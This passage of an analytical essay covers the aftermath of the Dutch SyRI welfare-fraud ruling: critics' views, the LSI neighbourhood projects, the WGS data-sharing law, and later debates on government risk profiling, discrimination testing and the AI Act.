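- It left Section 64 of the SUWI Act in force, so agencies could still form alliances and exchange data against fraud without SyRI.

The court struck down one way of analysing combined data but accepted the general arrangement that let agencies combine it, and that acceptance matters most for Wisman's argument about power.

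Several scholars have therefore described the ruling as narrower than the campaigners did. In a paper summary published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, researchers call the ruling's immediate effects limited. They point out that the judges said little about fraud detection or automated decisions in general, and that a court might approve a similar system with more transparency. Wieringa adds that the court could test only the legislation, not the system itself. The coalition had also asked whether such a system was desirable at all, a question the court left to politics.

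E.J. Dommering, an information law scholar who annotated the ruling of the Hague District Court (2020) for the law reports *Nederlandse Jurisprudentie*, went further and wrote that the ruling had not achieved the coalition's aim of stopping SyRI. This is too pessimistic if he meant the existing system, which had lost its legal basis. But he was right that the State could still try to build a version with better safeguards. He expected such lawsuits to improve legislation while politicians continued to set its direction.

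Dommering also thought the court's reasoning was circular. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights treats the protection in the ECHR as a minimum and may go beyond it, but the court also used the EU's data protection principles to interpret Article 8 ECHR. Dommering objected that the two belong to separate legal orders, and thought the court should have found a breach of the EU rules as well. Appelman and colleagues make a similar criticism, suggesting that the court may have preferred the flexibility of Article 8 to a technical analysis of the GDPR. They are unsure whether other courts will follow it.

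Their other objection, which is closer to Wisman's concerns, is that transparency is only a precondition for deciding whether the state should treat people this way at all. Even if everyone could read the risk model, someone would still have to decide whether fighting fraud justifies searching a whole district's records. Wisman made much the same point to *AlgorithmWatch* after the ruling, saying that a more transparent SyRI would still leave an "information asymmetry" between citizens and the state.

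## Wisman's alternatives and what followed the judgment

Wisman wanted the government to use its data earlier, when people apply for a benefit, so that applicants make fewer mistakes, rather than build a better version of SyRI. In his interview with the Asser Institute, he complained that the government had built a "high-tech surveillance system at the exit" instead of asking for the relevant data "at the gate".

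Wisman took his example, a home owner who receives a rent subsidy, from Carsten Herstel, a director-general at the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment. In November 2019 the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom gave SyRI its Big Brother Award for the year's biggest invasion of privacy. Herstel accepted the award for the ministry and, according to AlgorithmWatch, told the audience he found it logical that the government gets an alert when a home owner receives a rent subsidy. Detecting this hardly requires SyRI because, as Ronald Huissen of the Platform pointed out, the government already knows who owns which house and could check this before it grants the subsidy.

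Such a check also links data, but it compares two facts that matter for one rule, about a person who has just asked for money. It requires no secret model or search of the neighbours' records. The timing also matters to the applicant. If a home owner wrongly receives €200 a month and an agency finds out after three years, the person has to pay back €7,200 and may face a penalty. If the agency checks at the start, it refuses the application and there is no debt.

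However, a check on applications finds only what is wrong when someone applies. Recipients may later buy a house or move in with a partner. An automatic alert could flag a house purchase, since the government records it. Undeclared cohabitation may leave no clear record, which is why investigators turned to indirect indicators such as water use. The Hague District Court held that the coalition had not shown that better checks on applications would make SyRI unnecessary. That finding is reasonable in itself, but the court did not require the State to show beforehand that SyRI worked either.

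### How much fraud is intentional?

Wisman preferred prevention because he believed most of what the government calls fraud is unintentional. He said people do not know the rules or forget to report a change, and sometimes the government itself makes an administrative error. Even educated people in the Netherlands need help with their taxes and benefits. This is why the closed helpdesk in Rotterdam, which he knew about from a social worker, mattered to him. He even said that the accuracy of a SyRI signal was not the main issue if people unaware of any wrongdoing could be punished either way.

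He called this a known fact but gave no figures. Counts of detected violations would not show whether it is true, because enforcement does not distinguish between intentional and unintentional breaches, according to his account of a letter from State Secretary Van Ark. The same total may therefore include people who hide a second income and people who misread a form.

His view has some indirect support. Van Lieshout and Linssen (2022) studied an anti-fraud project in Utrecht for the municipality. In *LSI-Overvecht*, they report that teams on home visits several times met residents who did not know they were entitled to a benefit or allowance. These residents evidently had not mastered the rules, but this does not show what share of overpayments is deliberate.

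The 2018 letter that Wisman signed for Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten mentions an example from the United States in which thousands of people lost their benefits and 93% of the cases turned out to be mistakes. That figure is about false accusations, so it does not measure intent either.

Wisman's case for prevention does not depend much on exactly what share of false claims are deliberate. A check before payment stops a false claim whether the applicant is lying or confused. Intent matters more after payment, because penalising someone for an honest mistake is much harder to defend than asking for the money back.

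### One source and a log of every consultation

Wisman also wanted to change how government agencies handle the data they hold. He told AlgorithmWatch that data "must no longer be allowed to roam freely". He wanted each piece of data to stay in one authentic source, and each organisation to log every time someone consults its data. Citizens would be able to read these logs easily and challenge what they find.

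In the rent subsidy example, the agency would query the property register to find out whether the applicant owns a house, without receiving a copy of the register. The register would record who made the query and when. The applicant could later see this entry and object if the agency had no good reason to ask or if the answer was wrong. Under SyRI, agencies instead sent whole files to the Inlichtingenbureau, and residents had no such record.

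This explains why Wisman thought publishing the risk model would not be enough. Residents who know how the model works still do not know which officials have looked at their files. They could learn this from the log, but not how an official interpreted the data, so the log could not replace openness about the model. Many people would never read their log, although journalists, lawyers and organisations such as the Platform could help those who did.

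Wisman said that this kind of transparency followed from the SyRI ruling and the GDPR. The court held that people must reasonably be able to track their personal data, but it did not prescribe a log or a single source, so his proposal goes further than the judgment. The proposal is also compatible with some profiling, which he and Hendrickx accept may be legitimate if the agency's duties and the safeguards justify it.

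### Neighbourhood projects after SyRI

According to AlgorithmWatch, the judgment prompted the UWV and the tax administration to reassess their own fraud detection systems. Maranke Wieringa nevertheless expected a "lazy fix", a new SyRI with somewhat more transparency. Agencies did not need a new system to continue their joint LSI projects in the neighbourhoods, which they carried out under Section 64 of the SUWI Act, a provision the court had left in force.

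Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch investigative programme Argos revealed these projects. The journalists asked Utrecht in a freedom of information request whether it used algorithms to predict welfare fraud. The city answered that it did so only in Overvecht, a low-income district. Further documents showed that agencies had selected dozens of such neighbourhoods across the country.

The documents listed risk indicators, such as being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare, or having a partner abroad. The agencies also analysed age, gender, water and electricity use, vehicles, bank accounts and debts. Some project plans mentioned a risk model that the national benefits authority used to find suspicious addresses. The journalists later confirmed that this model was the algorithm involved in the childcare benefits scandal.

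Wisman commented that "after the SyRI ruling, these practices simply continued". The Overvecht project ran from December 2019 to March 2022, so he was right about the timing. Whether it was the same practice is less clear. Van Lieshout and Linssen describe how it worked:

1. Each agency searched its own files for *verwonderadressen*, addresses where something looked odd, and uploaded them to a secure system.
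2. An analyst combined the lists and looked for addresses that more than one agency had named.
3. The agencies discussed a selection of these addresses, added further information and decided whether there was enough reason for a home visit.

Officials therefore discussed individual cases, and the agencies initially exchanged only addresses. In this respect the project was more restrained than SyRI, which could combine 17 categories of data on every household in a district. But an agency could still use a risk model to draw up its own list. A match between two lists is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both agencies may flag an address for the same innocent reason, such as a resident forgetting to register a move.

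In Zaandam, where the authorities had selected an apartment building, a mother of three told Lighthouse Reports that inspectors on a home visit had gone through her family's laundry and asked whether her husband was having an affair. She said they also told her she could lose her benefits if she did not cooperate. This is one resident's account, but it shows that a signal, though not itself a penalty, may lead to an intrusive home visit.

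Evidence that the projects worked is thin. In Utrecht, participants considered the joint home visits much more effective than separate ones, but the study is based on 13 interviews, all with participants. The city had promised the council an independent study with a cost-benefit analysis, but the pandemic, privacy rules and some partners' reluctance hindered it. In Venlo, another municipality with such a project, Gemeente Venlo's *Eindrapport Wijkgerichte Aanpak Venlo* acknowledges that the project produced fewer signals than expected, possibly in part because of Covid-19 measures.

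After the journalists presented their findings, Carola Schouten, the minister responsible for poverty policy, announced an external review. In a letter to parliament, van Gennip and Schouten said the review would examine actual LSI cases to see whether agencies applied the privacy and non-discrimination safeguards. The research firm Pro Facto carried out the review with the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners. They studied documents and four projects, interviewed participants and outside experts, and discussed their findings in two group sessions.

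Pro Facto's *Privacy en non-discriminatie bij samenwerking in de Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams* (2024) is milder than Wisman's comment. The researchers found that the LSI paid a lot of attention to privacy, but that the agency proposing a project made many of the important choices and the partners did not know how the others selected the data they shared. Residents and judges could not see how the selection worked in the SyRI case, and in the LSI projects even the participating agencies could not fully see it, although they were jointly responsible for complying with the law.

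Pro Facto was more critical about discrimination, finding that the LSI had laid down too few measures against it and did not check well enough before, during and after projects whether they had discriminatory effects. The main gap was indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking criterion puts a particular group at a disadvantage. Suppose single mothers make up 10% of the households in a district but 30% of the addresses on the list. This would not prove discrimination, but someone should notice it and find out why, and the LSI had no mechanism for doing so.

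Van Hijum (2024), the next social affairs minister, told parliament that November in *Onderzoeken uitgevoerd ten behoeve van de Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams* that no neighbourhood projects were still running. The LSI would not start any new ones while it was working on the recommendations. It was also considering a new name because the old one had unwelcome associations for the public. The journalists and the coalition had achieved a pause, but the agencies still had the power to start projects again.

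### The WGS

Meanwhile, the government was working on the WGS, the broader law that critics called "Super SyRI". It allows public bodies, and in some cases private companies, to pool personal data and analyse them together, whereas SyRI was limited to government databases. According to the coalition's 2024 appeal to the Senate, published by Privacy First as *'Big Brother law' dangerous recipe for series of new benefits scandals*, participants could also share suspicions and blacklists, and coordinate measures such as blocking a bank account or refusing a licence.

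Wisman's most detailed objections concern the first draft. In the 2018 letter, the Platform objected that ministers could create new alliances by decree, without a separate act of parliament. The draft did not list the data an alliance could use, arranged no independent supervision and set no time limit for keeping risk reports, though even SyRI had a two-year limit. People who asked whether they were in the register would apparently be told only yes or no.

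The Platform was especially worried about purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may not freely reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Other protections depend on this rule, because nobody can judge which data are necessary without knowing what they are for. Harmless data can also become sensitive when an agency collects enough of them. The letter gives the example of a smart electricity meter that takes a reading every 15 minutes. The 96 readings from one day reveal little about a household, but a month of readings may even reveal its religion.

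The bill then changed considerably, and by 2020 it named four existing partnerships. The coalition complained that the government had added them only after its official advisers had given their opinions. Privacy First's *SyRI coalition exhorts cabinet* quotes Wisman as saying that personal data would become "fair game for mass surveillance" and could be used against people without suspicion or a concrete reason. The lower house passed the bill on 17 December 2020. The coalition noted in Privacy First's *SyRI coalition to Senate* that a parliamentary committee published its report on the childcare benefits scandal the same day.

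The lower house had also amended the bill in ways that met some of the criticism. The Platform had objected in its letter that a participant could withhold an explanation of the analysis for "weighty reasons", and members deleted that exception. They also banned algorithms whose results nobody can trace and check. On paper, the WGS therefore requires much more openness than the SyRI legislation did.

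In November 2021, the Senate received two rather different opinions on the amended bill. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021), acknowledged the improvements but advised the Senate not to adopt the bill as it stood. Like Wisman, it objected that the partnerships could analyse people's data without a clear and objective threshold of suspicion. It had suggested a system like the one for unusual financial transactions, in which someone reports something specific before any analysis. The government replied that under the WGS, such reports had to result from the data processing rather than prompt it. The SyRI case involved the same disagreement about whether the state needs a reason before it searches the data.

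Nine days later, the Council of State (Raad van State, 2021) concluded that the amended bill largely met the requirements for a law that restricts fundamental rights so heavily. It considered the bill an important improvement because the partnerships were already processing data without a statutory basis. It also pointed to new safeguards, such as a committee to assess whether data processing was lawful, regular privacy audits and a duty to explain the indicators to the public. The Council still wanted parliament to set out the essential features of any new partnership in statute, and it warned of discrimination. But it relied heavily on competent officials to apply the law with care.

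The SyRI case gives some reason to side with the data protection authority, because the court objected to weak safeguards in the legislation itself, which officials could not have fixed by acting carefully. The Council still had a point that a flawed legal basis may be better than none.

Wisman remained opposed to the bill when the Senate debated it in 2024. He warned that the partnerships would blacklist people, many of them blameless, without a court reviewing their cases, and that those people could not defend themselves. Timmer summarises, in *Privacy in Europe*, a talk from the same period in which Wisman discussed European rules on smart meters, cars and health data, and urged citizens to organise against lobbying by government and big business.

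The Data Processing by Partnerships Act (WGS) took effect on 1 March 2025, according to the Staatsblad (2025), the official law gazette. The Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) describes it as a law against organised crime, money laundering and criminal assets. The Act covers the Financial Expertise Centre; the regional information and expertise centres; the Care and Safety Houses, which deal with complex personal problems and crime; and iCOV, which traces criminal and unexplained wealth.

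"Super SyRI" is a somewhat misleading name for the law in its current form, because the LSI is not one of the four partnerships and ordinary checks on welfare recipients are not among the law's main purposes. The coalition was partly concerned about what might come later, since the bill also allowed new partnerships against large-scale misuse of public funds and services. In 2023 the government proposed that parliament would normally have to pass a statute to create one, and that a decree would suffice only in urgent situations (Staatscourant 2023).

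### Risk profiling without a specific law

Neither the SyRI ruling nor the WGS settled whether an agency needs a specific law to profile benefit recipients. The Hague court had left open whether a risk report was a fully automated decision under Article 22 GDPR. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union provided a test in a case about Schufa, a German credit agency. Schufa calculates how likely people are to repay a loan, and banks almost always refuse applicants with a low score. The Court held that the score itself was an automated decision because it largely determined the outcome, even though a bank employee formally made the final choice.

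For SyRI, the result of the test would depend on what the analysts did with the hits, which the State never disclosed. If they received 100 and passed on 95, the software had practically made the selection, whereas their own judgment counted for much more if they examined each case and passed on 40.

The Schufa ruling caused alarm in The Hague. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, explains that Dutch law has a general exception for automated decisions, but parliament deliberately excluded profiling from it. In March 2024, the State's lawyers advised that using profiling to select a taxpayer for extra checks was probably a prohibited automated decision. No sector had a specific law that permitted it, so all such profiling by public bodies might be unlawful.

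The data protection authority came to the opposite conclusion in October 2024. It advised that public bodies may use risk profiling without a specific law if they meet five conditions:

- They have investigated and addressed the risk of discrimination.
- They check regularly whether discrimination occurs anyway.
- The profiling has consequences only after meaningful human intervention.
- It does not automatically affect people significantly in some other way.
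- The people concerned can know enough about it.

SyRI would probably have failed the last two conditions, because people did not automatically learn of a risk report and the court considered its effect on them significant.

The cabinet adopted the advice, but Çapkurt finds it questionable. She considers parts of it hard to reconcile with Article 22 and argues that the authority overlooked the additional requirements of the ECHR and the EU Charter. Van Nispen, a member of parliament, put her objections to the government in *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen* (2025). He asked, among other things, whether the right to private life required a legal basis for profiling in any case. The government first replied that it needed more time.

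Çapkurt's position is closer to Wisman's concern about executive power, since a specific law would require parliament to decide what agencies may do. But such a law is only a modest safeguard, because SyRI also had one.

Two members of parliament, Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, proposed a different remedy in *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, a bill that they put out for public consultation. It would oblige public bodies to test risk profiling algorithms for discrimination by standard scientific methods. The tests would cover combinations of postcode, income and household composition, which can disadvantage a protected group even if the model does not use ethnicity or nationality. Public bodies would have to publish the results in a public register and mention them in letters to the people concerned.

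Such tests would have addressed the court's complaint that nobody could check SyRI for bias. But they would not answer Wisman's first objection, because a model can pass every test for discrimination and still search the records of people nobody suspects. The bill's authors accept risk profiling in principle and write that it can make social provision more effective and affordable.

They also argue that the EU's AI Act leaves a gap. The Act imposes special duties on high-risk AI systems, but its definition of AI excludes systems based only on rules that people have set. Fourteen Dutch ministries identified 273 algorithms with a significant impact on people, and only 13 of them count as high-risk AI under the Act. If SyRI was a simple decision tree with predetermined indicators, as the State told the court, it would probably fall outside the Act too. A system that learned its indicators from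 data could fall within the Act, though both systems might lead an inspector to visit the same person.

Supervision is another uncertainty. In a committee debate on 25 June, a member of the lower house noted that the data protection authority was preparing to supervise the AI Act on top of its growing list of other duties, and asked whether it had enough capacity and technical expertise for both (Tweede Kamer, 2026).
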